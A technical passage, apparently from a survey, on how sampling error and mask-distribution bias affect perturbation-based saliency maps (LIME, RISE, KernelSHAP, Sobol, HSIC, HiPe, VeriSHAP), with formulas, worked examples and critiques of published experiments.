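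They then ran the same four settings on 150 ImageNet images. For each image, they measured how much of the range from zero to the full score the masked images covered, and how much the coefficients varied relative to their mean. The near-uniform maps occurred where the range was narrow. When half-hidden versions of an image still produced a wide range of scores, LIME's map was much the same as the one from stratified sampling, their proposed remedy. However, a map with more variation isn't necessarily more accurate, because their measure of variation cannot show whether LIME highlighted the right superpixels.

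The fill also affects how much the scores vary. For a photograph of an indigo bunting divided into 84 superpixels, filling the hidden ones with black produced scores across the whole range. Filling them with their own mean colour left most scores near the top, because the bird remained recognisable. The scores can therefore vary too little for the regression when masking removes either too much evidence or too little.

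Shapley values depend far more on masks near the original image. In the Shapley formula, every size of S has the same total weight. With 50 cells, a tenth of the weight therefore goes to comparisons in which at most five cells are hidden, and another tenth to the nearly empty images. Rashid and colleagues show that the Shapley weight of a single mask is inversely proportional to the chance that LIME's coin tosses produce a mask of that size. LIME thus draws most of its masks from the sizes where a single mask has the least weight in a Shapley value.

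### What LIME settles on

It is tempting to describe all this as sampling error and prescribe more masks. Garreau and Mardaoui provide the means to check, because they worked out what LIME's coefficients approach as N grows. Their general formula combines three weighted averages of the score, taken over all masks, over the masks that show the superpixel in question, and over the masks that show each of the others. If the kernel is so wide that all masks get equal weight, it simplifies to

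$$b_i = 2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[u(S)\mid i\in S] - \mathbb{E}[u(S)]\big).$$

The first expectation is the RISE value at p = 0.5. So if both methods use the same cells and fill, wide-kernel LIME gives the RISE value minus the overall mean, times two.

For the animal whose face must be visible, the formula gives the face a coefficient of 0.000019 and each of the other 49 superpixels 0.000012. These values use all $2^{50}$ masks and so have no sampling error, but the map is still nearly uniform. Drawing more masks would only bring LIME closer to these values. Near-original images are as rare among all the masks as among 1,000 random ones. The map fails to show what happens near the image because of perturbation-choice bias, since coin tosses are the wrong mask distribution for that purpose.

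In other cases the limit is reasonable. Garreau and Mardaoui derived it for a detector that returns 1 when every pixel of a certain shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise, with hidden superpixels set to black. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the rest get 0. If it extends over m superpixels, each of them gets about $1/2^{m-1}$ when the kernel is wide. When they ran LIME five times with 1,000 masks on a handwritten digit, the results were close to this prediction. But the coefficient halves with every additional superpixel the shape touches, even if only a tiny part of the shape falls inside it. A shape spread over five superpixels gets about 1/16 in each, so the same shape can look decisive or negligible depending on where the superpixel boundaries fall.

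For a linear model, a superpixel's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of each pixel's weight in the model times the difference between the pixel and its fill. The kernel width does not affect it. If a network is smooth enough, a linear function can approximate it, using the averaged gradients from integrated gradients as slopes and the filled image as the baseline. For this approximation, each superpixel's coefficient is the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients.

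Garreau and Mardaoui tested the approximation on 1,000 images per model by comparing the five superpixels that each method ranked highest. They measured overlap as the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either. On small photographs, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a 12-layer network. On ImageNet-type images, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. An overlap of 0.35 means the lists share between two and three of their five superpixels. Random choice would give about 0.05, so the methods are related, but for large networks they agree too little for one to replace the other. Some of the disagreement may come from LIME's sampling error, since the comparison used LIME runs and not the exact limit.

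Even a perfect match between LIME's limit and integrated gradients would not have shown that the limit is the right target. Integrated gradients also gives no weight to pixels that match the baseline, and Garreau and Mardaoui did not evaluate it as an explanation. They also note that the link between the two methods disappears for models that are not smooth. In a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the gradient is zero everywhere, so integrated gradients is zero too, regardless of LIME's output.

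The theory is of little help in estimating how far an actual LIME map is from its limit. The number of masks the theorem requires grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and is also multiplied by the enormous factor for the kernel width. Garreau and Mardaoui call the guarantee poor when there are many superpixels or the kernel is narrow.

Bansal and colleagues compared LIME maps made with five random seeds, and maps made with 500 and 1,000 masks, for 1,735 ImageNet images with 50 superpixels each. The maps changed in both comparisons. One similarity measure, based on the pattern of edges in the map, stayed high, probably because every map of an image has the same superpixel outlines. Two noisy maps can therefore look similar even when their coefficients differ.

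Varying the number of superpixels, which changes the limit itself, moved the average insertion score 130 times as much as varying the seed did. This ratio understates the seed's effect on a single image because it comes from averages over 1,735 images, in which random errors largely cancel and systematic ones do not. If the seed's effects are independent between images, its effect on a single image is about 42 times its effect on the average. The number of superpixels would then matter perhaps three times as much as the seed for a single map, and both would be worth checking.

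### Two sources of noise in KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, estimates Shapley values from a random sample of feature subsets, using LIME's regression with the Shapley weighting. The random choice of subsets is one source of sampling error, as the choice of masks is in LIME.

The other source is the replacement for hidden features. Instead of using one fixed baseline value, KernelSHAP usually takes the missing values from a background sample of other examples and averages the results:

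$$\hat u(S) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} f\big(x_S,\, r^{(b)}_{D\setminus S}\big),$$

where f is the model's output, $x_S$ are the visible features of the example under explanation, and $r^{(b)}$ is the b-th background example. A different background sample changes the score of almost every subset. Trying all $2^k$ subsets would eliminate the first error and leave the second untouched, since the result would be the exact Shapley values for that particular background sample.

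Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied the second source experimentally in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They trained one small neural network on a table of breast-cancer measurements with 30 features, then ran KernelSHAP 20 times on the same trained network, with a new random background sample each time. They compared all 435 pairs of features and called a pair unstable if its order of importance flipped in more than 10% of runs.

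| What varied | Unstable pairs | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Background sample of 50 | 47 (11%) | 0.03 |
| Background sample of 200 | 18 (4%) | 0.02 |
| The network (20 trained from different random starts) | 380 (87%) | 0.28 |

Since the network and the data were the same in all 20 runs, the method caused the flips in the first two rows, not the model. Using four times as many background examples took four times the computation and cut the number of unstable pairs by a factor of 2.6. Caraker and colleagues consider 50 adequate for detecting differences between retrained networks, which are much larger. But for someone explaining a single deployed network, who has no use for that comparison, an 11% share of unstable pairs is a reason to use more background examples.

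The experiment did not vary the drawn subsets separately, so it does not show how much noise they add. Its numbers also don't apply to saliency maps, because the data were tabular and the rankings were of overall importance, which averages over many examples and so removes some of the noise in an explanation of a single case. With images, whether the background sample adds noise depends on the fill. A fixed black or grey baseline has no background sample, so only the drawn subsets add noise. If hidden cells are replaced with patches from randomly chosen photographs, the choice of photographs adds noise too, so the number of photographs matters as well as the number of masks.

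## Measuring and reducing the sampling error

The simplest way to measure sampling error is to compute the map twice with independently drawn masks, keeping every other setting the same, and correlate the two sets of cell values. A correlation near 1 means that the choice of masks hardly affected the map, while one near 0 means that most of the differences between cells are noise. This test doesn't require the exact map.

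*GeoXplain* provides a recent example using RISE maps for Aurora, a weather-forecasting model. The maps show which parts of an input field, such as temperature, influence a forecast, such as humidity over the Alps. Each mask starts from an 18 by 36 grid over the globe, and the hidden areas fade into a smoothed copy of the same field. Maps made from independent sets of masks had a correlation of about 0.06 using 32 masks and about 0.68 using 1,024. The checks cover only nine case variants on a single model, and *GeoXplain* describes the results as preliminary.

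### Predicting how many masks are enough

Suppose that each cell's value is its exact value plus noise, and that the noise in one run is independent of the noise in the other. If the exact values have variance V across the cells, and the noise has variance W/N, the expected correlation is roughly

$$r = \frac{V}{V + W/N} = \frac{N}{N+N_0},\qquad N_0 = \frac{W}{V}.$$

$N_0$ is the number of masks at which the noise is as large as the true differences between cells, so the agreement between two runs is 0.5. For Aurora, an agreement of 0.68 at 1,024 masks gives an $N_0$ of about 480. The formula then predicts an agreement of 0.06 at 32 masks, which matches the other measurement. Reaching 0.90 would take about 4,300 masks, and reaching 0.95 about 9,000.

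*GeoXplain* also reports a self-correlation that rises from about 0.30 at 32 masks to 1.00 at 1,024. This appears to compare each partial map with the final map from the same run. Two such maps have masks in common, and therefore noise in common. With n masks out of a final M, their expected correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+N_0/M}{1+N_0/n}},$$

which gives 0.30 for 32 masks out of 1,024, again as measured. It has to reach 1.00 at the end, when the map is compared with itself. Watching a map settle during a run is therefore a poor test. Halfway through, at 512 masks, the partial map would correlate at 0.87 with the final one, while two independent 512-mask maps would correlate at only 0.52.

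One can estimate the sampling error from a single run by splitting its masks into two halves, computing a map from each, and correlating the two maps. If the halves correlate at r, two full-length runs should correlate at 2r/(1 + r). For example, if two 1,024-mask maps correlate at 0.68, their average should correlate at 0.81 with a map from another 2,048 masks. A map's correlation with the exact map is higher, at the square root of its correlation with another map made from the same number of masks, because the exact map has no sampling error.

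Agreement can also be low because no cell matters. In that case V is zero, and the correlation stays near zero for any N. The size of the disagreement helps to distinguish this case from an N that is too small. If the score is a probability and two runs typically differ by 0.002 for the same cell, the map is flat for most practical purposes, however poorly the runs correlate.

### Repairs that need no extra model runs

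Two small changes to RISE's arithmetic completely remove the noise that appears when every masked image gets the same score c. One is to subtract the mean score $\bar u$ before averaging:

$$\hat a_i = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(u(S_n)-\bar u)\,z_{n,i}.$$

When every score equals c, every term is zero, so the whole map is zero. The other correction is to divide by $K_i$, the number of masks that left cell i visible, instead of by pN. Each cell's value is then $cK_i/K_i = c$, so the map is again flat. With soft-edged masks, the equivalent of $K_i$ is the pixel's total visibility over all masks.

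*GeoXplain* combines the two changes. It centres both the scores and the visibilities, then divides by the variance of the visibility. With hard-edged cells, this gives the mean score with the cell visible minus the mean score with it hidden. The $N_0$ of 480 is for this version, and the original estimator would probably have needed more masks.

Fitting a linear regression to all the cells at once reduces the sampling error further. If a mask shows the head and the grass together, the regression uses the other masks to separate their effects. With equal weights and no penalty, its exact ranking is the same as RISE's, as the wide-kernel limit of LIME showed. The table gives the approximate number of random masks needed to put one cell two standard deviations above another in the three-cell dog image.

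| Calculation | Head above grass | Body above grass |
|---|---|---|
| RISE as published | 240 | 3,700 |
| Divide by actual visibility | 70 | 1,200 |
| Subtract the mean score | 40 | 870 |
| Fit all cells in one regression | 18 | 220 |

The smallest numbers are rough because the calculation assumes a large N. The savings on a real image depend on how its scores vary, and the regression needs many more masks than cells. The methods in all four rows use the same masks and scores, so anyone who stored them can recompute an old map in seconds.

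### Warning signs in LIME, and stratified masks

LIME already fits a regression, but it can fail when almost all of its masks hide about half the image. Rashid and colleagues propose two numbers that reveal this without a second run. Range coverage is the gap between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the masked scores, divided by the score of the original image:

$$RC = \frac{Q_{99}(u)-Q_{1}(u)}{u(D)}.$$

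A value near zero means that the regression has almost no variation to explain. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the superpixels' coefficients divided by their mean, so a ratio near zero means that the map is nearly uniform. In their plots, Rashid and colleagues highlight images where this ratio falls below one.

Their remedy is to draw masks of all sizes equally often. For each mask, the algorithm picks a probability q at random between 0 and 1, then makes each superpixel visible with probability q. Every number of visible superpixels from 0 to k is then equally likely. To keep the regression unbiased, they multiply LIME's usual weight for a mask with s visible superpixels by

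$$\frac{k+1}{2^k}\binom{k}{s},$$

which is how often coin tosses produce that size relative to the new algorithm.

With stratified masks, the coefficients for the hyena photograph varied much more than with ordinary LIME, and the maps marked the same part of the image at all four settings, from 50 to 200 superpixels. On the 150 ImageNet images, stratified sampling consistently covered the score range well and avoided many of the near-uniform maps. On average, the regression also explained a larger share of the variation in the scores.

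These measures favour the new method partly because of how it samples masks. With 50 superpixels, about one stratified mask in 51 shows the whole image and about one in 51 hides all of it, so range coverage will be close to 1 for almost any confident classifier. Stratified sampling also makes the scores vary strongly with the number of visible superpixels, and a linear function can capture much of that variation.

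At k = 50, stratified LIME's weight correction multiplies the weight of a mask with 25 visible superpixels by 5.7 and that of a mask with 45 visible by about one ten-millionth, so the masks closest to the original image have practically no influence on the fit. With this correction, stratified LIME converges on the same map as ordinary LIME, so it can reduce sampling error but not perturbation-choice bias. In the earlier example of the animal whose face must be visible, both methods would converge on a nearly uniform map.

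Unequal weights can even add noise. If the scores vary equally at every mask size, 1,000 stratified masks carry about as much information as 250 ordinary masks for an image with 50 superpixels, or 125 for an image with 200. Stratification helps when the informative scores come from mask sizes that coin tosses rarely produce. The consistent spot on the hyena suggests that this happens with real classifiers, but greater variation between coefficients could also be noise.

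Rashid and colleagues ran every setting ten times but reported averages, not how well the runs agreed. They also did not test whether hiding the highlighted superpixels lowers the score faster. All the maps explain ResNet-50. The derivation leaves out the ridge penalty that the software applies by default. They mention a version that weights all mask sizes equally, which would change LIME's limit, but leave it for later work.

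### Spreading the masks more evenly

Independent random masks leave gaps and clusters. A low-discrepancy sequence places each new point in a gap left by earlier ones, so averages over the points usually converge faster. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) uses such a sequence together with a different measure of importance.

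Their masks dim each cell by a varying amount instead of only showing or hiding it. A cell's importance is its total Sobol index, the share of the variance in the score that involves the cell, alone or in combination with others:

$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(u \mid \text{all cells except } i)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(u)}.$$

The estimator for $T_i$ uses two sets of N masks, A and B. For each cell i, it copies every mask in A but takes the value of cell i from the matching mask in B. It then divides the average squared change in the score by twice the variance of the score. If the score never changes, every change is exactly zero, so a high but constant score adds no noise. For the dog image with on-off masks, the exact indices are 0.64 for the head, 0.36 for the body and 0.16 for the grass. They add up to more than 1 because each interaction counts towards every cell involved.

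The method takes N(k + 2) model runs, where k is the number of grid cells. An 11 by 11 grid (k = 121) with N = 32 takes 3,936 runs, about half of RISE's usual 8,000, but each cell's importance is then estimated from only 32 comparisons. The index also has no sign, so a cell that suppresses the class can rank as high as one that supports it. Fel and colleagues offer a variant that takes the sign from occlusion.

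The convergence test used 500 ImageNet images and compared short runs of each method with a map from 10,000 runs of the same method. The table gives the average rank correlation on a 7 by 7 grid.

| Model runs | Sobol attribution | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 7,000 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Sobol attribution clearly settled faster, but the experiment changed the masks, the formula and the definition of importance together, so it does not show how much the even spacing contributed. The comparison may also overstate the method's advantage, because a Sobol sequence is deterministic and a short unscrambled run is likely to reuse masks from the long run it is compared with. Repeating an unscrambled run also gives the same map and a meaningless correlation of 1, so the repeat-and-correlate test needs a new random scrambling for each run.

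The extrapolation formula also overestimates RISE's figure at 7,000 masks. Allowing for noise in the 10,000-run map, the $N_0$ that fits 0.65 at 1,000 masks predicts about 0.88 at 7,000, but the measured value is 0.73. One possible reason is that the averages combine images whose maps settle quickly with others whose maps are nearly flat, which would make the average rise early and then stall. It is safer to estimate $N_0$ separately for each image that matters.

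HSIC attribution, from Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, needs fewer runs because it uses every mask for every cell. HSIC stands for the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. With $K$ and $L$ as tables of the similarities between every pair of masks, $K$ for the state of one cell and $L$ for the score, the estimate is

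$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}_i = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH),$$

where H subtracts the means. For a cell that is visible in half of the masks, this amounts to comparing the distribution of scores when it is visible with the distribution when it is hidden. If the similarity between two scores were simply their product, the result would be proportional to the squared difference between the two mean scores, and the cells would rank by the size of their effect in a centred RISE map. The similarity function that Novello and colleagues chose also responds to other differences, such as a change in spread.

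One method draws on-off masks by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each cell's range into N equal slices and uses each slice once. After rounding to visible or hidden, every cell is visible in exactly half of the masks. This balance alone would remove the noise that a constant score produces in RISE. The method was tested on a 7 by 7 grid with 764 or 1,536 masks. With 764, it took 0.96 seconds for ResNet-50, compared with 8.4 seconds for RISE and 5.3 for Sobol attribution.

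Novello and colleagues report slightly better deletion scores for the longer version of HSIC than for RISE (0.105 against 0.114 on ResNet-50), but RISE did better on insertion (0.554 against 0.481). They suggest that RISE's maps score higher on insertion because they are more diffuse. The methods therefore differ in more than speed, and a user who wants the quantity RISE estimates cannot substitute HSIC. Using every mask for every cell explains HSIC's advantage over Sobol attribution but not over RISE, which does the same. The experiments do not include RISE with the mean subtracted, which might have closed part of the gap.

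### Letting the data decide when to stop

A fixed number of samples N is too small for some images and wasteful for others. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) instead uses a statistical test to set N, for a version of LIME that selects a few important features one at a time. Each step adds the feature that correlates most strongly with the part of the score not yet explained. The choice is unstable if the second-strongest correlation is so close that new samples might reverse the order.

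If $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ are the leader's and runner-up's estimated correlations, S-LIME accepts the leader only when

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2 > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

Here n is the number of samples so far, $\hat\sigma^2/n$ is the estimated variance of the gap, and $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The factor of 2 is there because a repeat run would have noise of its own. If the gap is too small, with an observed value $Z$ in place of $Z_\alpha$, the method increases the sample to

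$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z}\right)^2$$

and starts the selection again. With Z = 0.5, for instance, 1,000 samples become about 10,800. Two features with equal effects would keep the algorithm running indefinitely, so Zhou and colleagues set an upper limit.

"S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation" measured stability as the number of features that two runs both selected, divided by the number that either selected. In 20 runs on one breast-cancer record, the average for the top five features rose from 0.59 with LIME to 0.85 with S-LIME. For a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 600 patient measurements, the average rose from 0.26 to 1.00 on one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 on another. However, LIME had 1,000 samples in these comparisons, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the cancer record and 100,000 for the sepsis patients. The results therefore show that S-LIME's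 test for whether to draw more samples finds cases that need them, but not that S-LIME is more stable than LIME with the same number of samples.

These experiments used tables and time series, not images. The standard image version of LIME keeps all the superpixels instead of selecting a few, but the same comparison works for any two cells whose order matters. However, Zhou and colleagues compare only the two leading features at each step, without correcting for the other candidates. Testing after every batch of masks and stopping at the first success also raises the chance of a false success above the nominal 5%.

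### Better estimates of Shapley values

Shapley values weight all mask sizes equally, so they identify the face in the animal example, while LIME does not. The exact Shapley value is 0.22 for the face and 0.016 for every other superpixel. Stratified masks suit Shapley values well because here no correction has to cancel the weight of the nearly complete images.

One way to estimate Shapley values is to reveal the cells in random orders and record how much each adds to the score. Paired sampling follows every order with its reverse. A cell that comes early in one order comes late in the other, so each pair includes its effect both with few other cells visible and with many. This removes all the error caused by interactions between two cells. Pairing helps most when the score depends on a few cells at a time. In the dog image, where only a small three-way interaction remains, pairing reduces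 the variance by a factor of 43 for the head, 41 for the body and 7 for the grass, for the same number of orders. For the animal's face, whose effect depends on 39 other superpixels, pairing reduces it by only 28%.

The counterpart for on-off masks is to follow each mask with its complement, which shows the cells the first one hid. Every cell is then visible in exactly half of the masks, so the constant-score noise disappears from unmodified RISE as well.

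Leverage-score sampling applies to KernelSHAP, which finds Shapley values by regression. A mask's leverage is how much its own score influences the value that the regression fits to it. Under the Shapley weighting, a mask with s of its k cells visible has leverage $1/\binom{k}{s}$. There are $\binom{k}{s}$ masks of that size, so each size from 1 to k − 1 has a total leverage of 1. Sampling by leverage therefore means choosing a size uniformly, then choosing a random mask of that size. The weights in the regression are then corrected for this sampling. With 50 cells, sampling in proportion to the Shapley weights instead would produce masks with one visible cell about 13 times as often as masks with 25.

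Regression-adjusted sampling first fits a simple model g to the scores, such as a linear function or a set of decision trees, for which exact Shapley values are easy to compute. Because Shapley values add up across functions,

$$\phi_i(u) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(u-g),$$

and only the last term needs sampling. If g explains 90% of the variance in the scores, an estimator that averages raw scores needs roughly a tenth as many masks. Subtracting the mean in RISE is the same idea with a constant g. Fitting g on one half of the masks and estimating the remainder on the other half avoids bias from using the same scores twice. But a linear g brings no benefit when the estimator already works with differences between consecutive masks, because it shifts all of a cell's differences by the same amount.

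### Errors that better sampling leaves in place

None of these methods reduces perturbation-choice bias. Zhou and colleagues say that S-LIME's test controls the variation from sampling, but not the effect of parameter choices or differences between retrained models.

Innani, You and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that RISE-style maps need thousands of model runs for each microscope slide of tissue. They also note that black or solid-colour patches create shapes that do not occur in tissue, which distort the map. Better sampling could cut the number of runs to hundreds, but the patches would still not look like tissue.

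The repeat-and-correlate test also does not detect rare extremes. If one mask among $2^{49}$ changes the decision, two RISE runs of 8,000 masks will almost certainly both miss it, and their saliency maps can still correlate almost perfectly.

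## When every perturbation must be covered, and what that costs

Fel and colleagues argue that saliency maps should come from bounds on the model's output instead of samples, because maps made from a sample of masks contain errors and nobody can run a model on every possible mask. Verified perturbation analysis covers a whole set of perturbations at once by computing output bounds that hold for every image in the set.

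The first three statements are true, but the conclusion also requires two assumptions. One is that the errors are large because sampling tries only a tiny share of the masks, but that share hardly matters when estimating an average. The other is that bounds yield the quantity the sampled map was meant to estimate, but EVA measures worst-case importance, which is not what RISE, LIME or Shapley values measure.

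### Averages do not need full coverage

An opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a city, because its error depends on how many people answer, not on what fraction of the population they are. The same is true of masks. Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise. If n independent scores all lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their mean is more than t away from the true mean is at most

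$$2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

The number of possible masks does not appear in it. For a map with k cells, adding up this chance over the cells shows that all of them are within t of their exact RISE values, with 95% confidence, if each cell is visible in at least

$$n = \frac{\ln(40k)}{2t^2}$$

masks. For 64 cells and t = 0.05, n is about 1,570. With masks drawn in complementary pairs, each cell is visible in exactly half of them, so the total is about 3,140, out of more than $10^{19}$. With 1,000 cells, the number of possible masks rises to about $10^{301}$, but the number needed rises only to about 4,240.

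Increasing precision takes far more masks than increasing coverage. Estimating the values of the 64 cells to within 0.01 instead of 0.05 takes 25 times as many masks, about 78,500. The extra precision matters in the dog image because the exact RISE values of the body and the grass differ by only 0.025. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most widely spread scores possible, so most images need fewer masks.

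Shapley values need more model runs, but again the number does not depend on $2^k$. Each random order of the cells gives one marginal effect per cell, between −1 and 1. About 6,300 orders are enough to estimate all 64 Shapley values to within 0.05, which takes roughly 400,000 runs.

An accurate average can still be the wrong quantity to measure. In the example of the animal whose face must be visible, a RISE map from 3,140 masks would be accurate to within 0.05 but would fail to show the importance of the face.

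### Random draws miss the maximum

Suppose a score is the sum of the 784 pixel values in a 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit, and each pixel may change by up to ε in either direction. The score increases most, by 784ε, when every pixel rises by ε. In a random draw, the increases and decreases mostly cancel. If each change is uniform between −ε and ε, the total change has a standard deviation of about 16ε, and the best of 10,000 draws reaches about 62ε, or 8% of the true maximum. A million draws reach about 10%. Reaching half the maximum would take more than $10^{140}$ draws.

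The same 10,000 draws are excellent for estimating the average change, which is zero. They place it within about 0.3ε.

This shortfall could ruin a worst-case saliency map. EVA scores a cell by how much the largest margin drops when the cell is held fixed. On a 12 by 12 grid, each cell covers about 5.4 of the 784 pixels, so the true drop in this example is 5.4ε. With sampled maxima, the expected drop is only 0.2ε, while the best of 10,000 draws varies by about 5ε between sets of draws, so the map would be almost entirely noise.

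However, this argument applies only to random draws, and a search can still find the maximum. The gradient of this score shows that every pixel should rise, which gives the exact maximum. Without the gradient, changing one pixel at a time would show the same thing in 784 runs. On a real network, a search may stop at a local peak, so its result is only a lower limit on the maximum. A sound bound, which covers every perturbation, gives an upper limit. The true maximum lies between the two limits, so it is known precisely only if they are close together.

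Fel and colleagues tested a version of EVA that uses the largest margin among random draws instead of bounds. Fidelity in this table is another measure of how well the map matches the model's behaviour.

| Images and method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Fidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, bounds | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 |
| Handwritten digits, random draws | 0.101 | 0.621 | 0.378 |
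| Small photographs, bounds | 0.164 | 0.290 | 0.352 |
| Small photographs, random draws | 0.184 | 0.270 | 0.397 |

Bounds gave somewhat better maps in five of the six comparisons, but the sampled maps were still useful. Trained networks, unlike the equal-weight sum, probably depend much more on some cells than on others, so even a poor estimate of the maximum can rank the cells fairly well. The comparison scores don't show that a map needs full coverage to be good. The sampled version took 11 times as long as the bounds on the digits and 15 times as long on the photographs.

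What does need full coverage is a claim about every perturbation, such as that no change within ε can alter the decision.

### The cost of trying every mask

If the perturbation space is finite, the direct way to cover it is to run the model on every mask. The table assumes the model processes 10,000 images a second.

| Cells | Possible masks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 7 seconds |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 30 hours |
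| 49 | 560 trillion | 1,800 years |
| 64 | $1.8\times10^{19}$ | 58 million years |

Each additional cell doubles the time, so a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more cells in the same time.

A 4 by 4 grid is easy to cover completely, and the resulting map has no sampling error. But on a 224 by 224 image, each cell is 56 pixels wide, so the map can't show whether the network used a dog's eye or its ear if both are in the same cell. Enumeration works best when the image has few natural regions. For example, a scanned page with 20 blocks of text has about a million masks, which take less than two minutes to evaluate.

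If pixels can change by any amount up to ε, there are infinitely many altered images, so only a bound can cover them all. Testing only the extremes, with every pixel moved by exactly −ε or +ε, would still leave about $10^{236}$ images for 784 pixels, and it could miss the network's largest margin, which may occur at intermediate values.

### Subdividing only the regions that matter

*Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) proposes hierarchical perturbation, or HiPe, which avoids most of the masks by ignoring the parts of the image that seem unimportant. It starts with large regions and divides only those that affect the score.

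For a 224 by 224 image, HiPe begins with an 8 by 8 grid and replaces each of the 49 overlapping blocks of 2 by 2 cells, in turn, with the block's mean colour. It adds any drop in the score to the saliency map over that block and ignores any increase. It then halves the width of the cells and repeats the process, but only for blocks where the map reaches the midpoint between its current lowest and highest values. It stops when the cells reach a minimum size or no block reaches that midpoint.

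On photographs from the COCO dataset, HiPe took 0.94 seconds per map and RISE took 25.9. The highest point fell on the right object in 54.6% of HiPe's maps and 55.6% of RISE's. HiPe did better on insertion (0.68 against 0.65) and worse on deletion (0.43 against 0.40). Cooper and colleagues also argue that RISE needs more masks for larger images. By Hoeffding's inequality, that is true only if the grid becomes finer or the effects become smaller, because the number of pixels does not itself affect how many masks are needed.

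HiPe depends on every important region lowering the score noticeably when it is hidden on its own. In the dog image, hiding the head lowers the score by 0.20, the body by 0.10 and the grass by 0.30. HiPe would not subdivide the body, because its drop is below the midpoint of 0.20, even though the body has a higher Shapley value than the grass. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that HiPe misses cases where hiding two separate objects together, such as a microwave and an oven, has a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. RISE can detect such effects with enough masks. HiPe may also discard both of two dogs if either is enough for the class "dog", because hiding only one would barely change the score.

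HiPe has no sampling error because it draws no random masks. It is fast because it leaves most combinations untested, so it does not provide full coverage.

### Exact Shapley values

For some models, one can calculate an average over all masks without trying them all. If the score is a linear function of the visible cells, a cell's marginal effect is the same whichever other cells are visible. That effect is its Shapley value, and k + 1 runs are enough for a map of k cells.

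Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, worked out how far such shortcuts extend when hidden features take independent random values. They proved that computing exact Shapley values is then about as hard as computing the model's mean output. Shapley values add up to the score of the actual input minus the mean output, so subtracting their sum from the score gives the mean. To get Shapley values from means, one computes the mean repeatedly, each time changing the probability that features keep their actual values, then solves linear equations for the sums in the Shapley formula.

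A related formula applies to saliency maps with a fixed baseline value:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \Big(\mathbb{E}_q[u(S)\mid i\in S] - \mathbb{E}_q[u(S)\mid i\notin S]\Big)\,dq.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the mean over masks that leave each cell visible with probability q. For the head in the dog image, the difference in brackets is $0.6(1-q)^2 + 0.9q(1-q) + 0.2q^2$, which integrates to 0.417, the Shapley value found earlier.

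If features are independent, the mean output of linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees is easy to compute, so their exact Shapley values are easy to compute too. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing these values is #P-hard for logistic regression and for networks with sigmoid activations (smooth S-shaped functions). This makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The features' distribution matters as much as the model. If hidden values follow the combinations that occur in a dataset, the problem is #P-hard even for a model that just returns one of its inputs.

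*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extends this analysis to several versions of Shapley values, including the one with a fixed baseline. It shows that the difficulty of computing them depends on the version, the type of model and the distribution, so a hardness result for one combination may not apply to another.

These results concern computing exact values in the worst case. They don't rule out estimating the values by sampling, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to any model whose scores lie between 0 and 1, including logistic regression. A particular network and image may also be much easier than the worst case.

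VeriSHAP, an algorithm by Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, looks for such easy cases. It computes bounds on the score over a whole group of masks and splits the group if the bounds are too far apart. To fix the state of s cells, with r of them visible, is to define a group. For the Shapley value of any other cell, the group's total weight is

$$\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

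In the dog image, the marginal effect of the head ranges from 0.20 to 0.70, so its Shapley value must lie between those numbers. Splitting the masks by whether the body is visible gives two groups, each with a weight of 1/2. When the body is visible, the head always adds 0.20, so this group contributes exactly 0.10 and needs no further work. When the body is hidden, the head adds 0.60 or 0.70, so this group contributes between 0.30 and 0.35. The Shapley value is therefore between 0.40 and 0.45 after a single split. Another split gives exactly 0.417. (This example uses the tightest possible bounds. The ones computed for a network are usually looser, so it takes more splits.)

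Boetius and colleagues applied VeriSHAP to a small convolutional network and a handwritten digit divided into an 8 by 8 grid, with zero as the baseline value. Although there are $2^{64}$ possible masks, the bounds showed the main pattern after 25 seconds and became exact after 34. They attribute this speed to the score being constant across many masks. The blank background probably helped, because if zero stands for black, hiding a cell without ink changes nothing. A digit that touches 30 of the 64 cells would produce about a billion different masked images instead of $10^{19}$. Photographs have fewer empty cells, so the result may not carry over to them.

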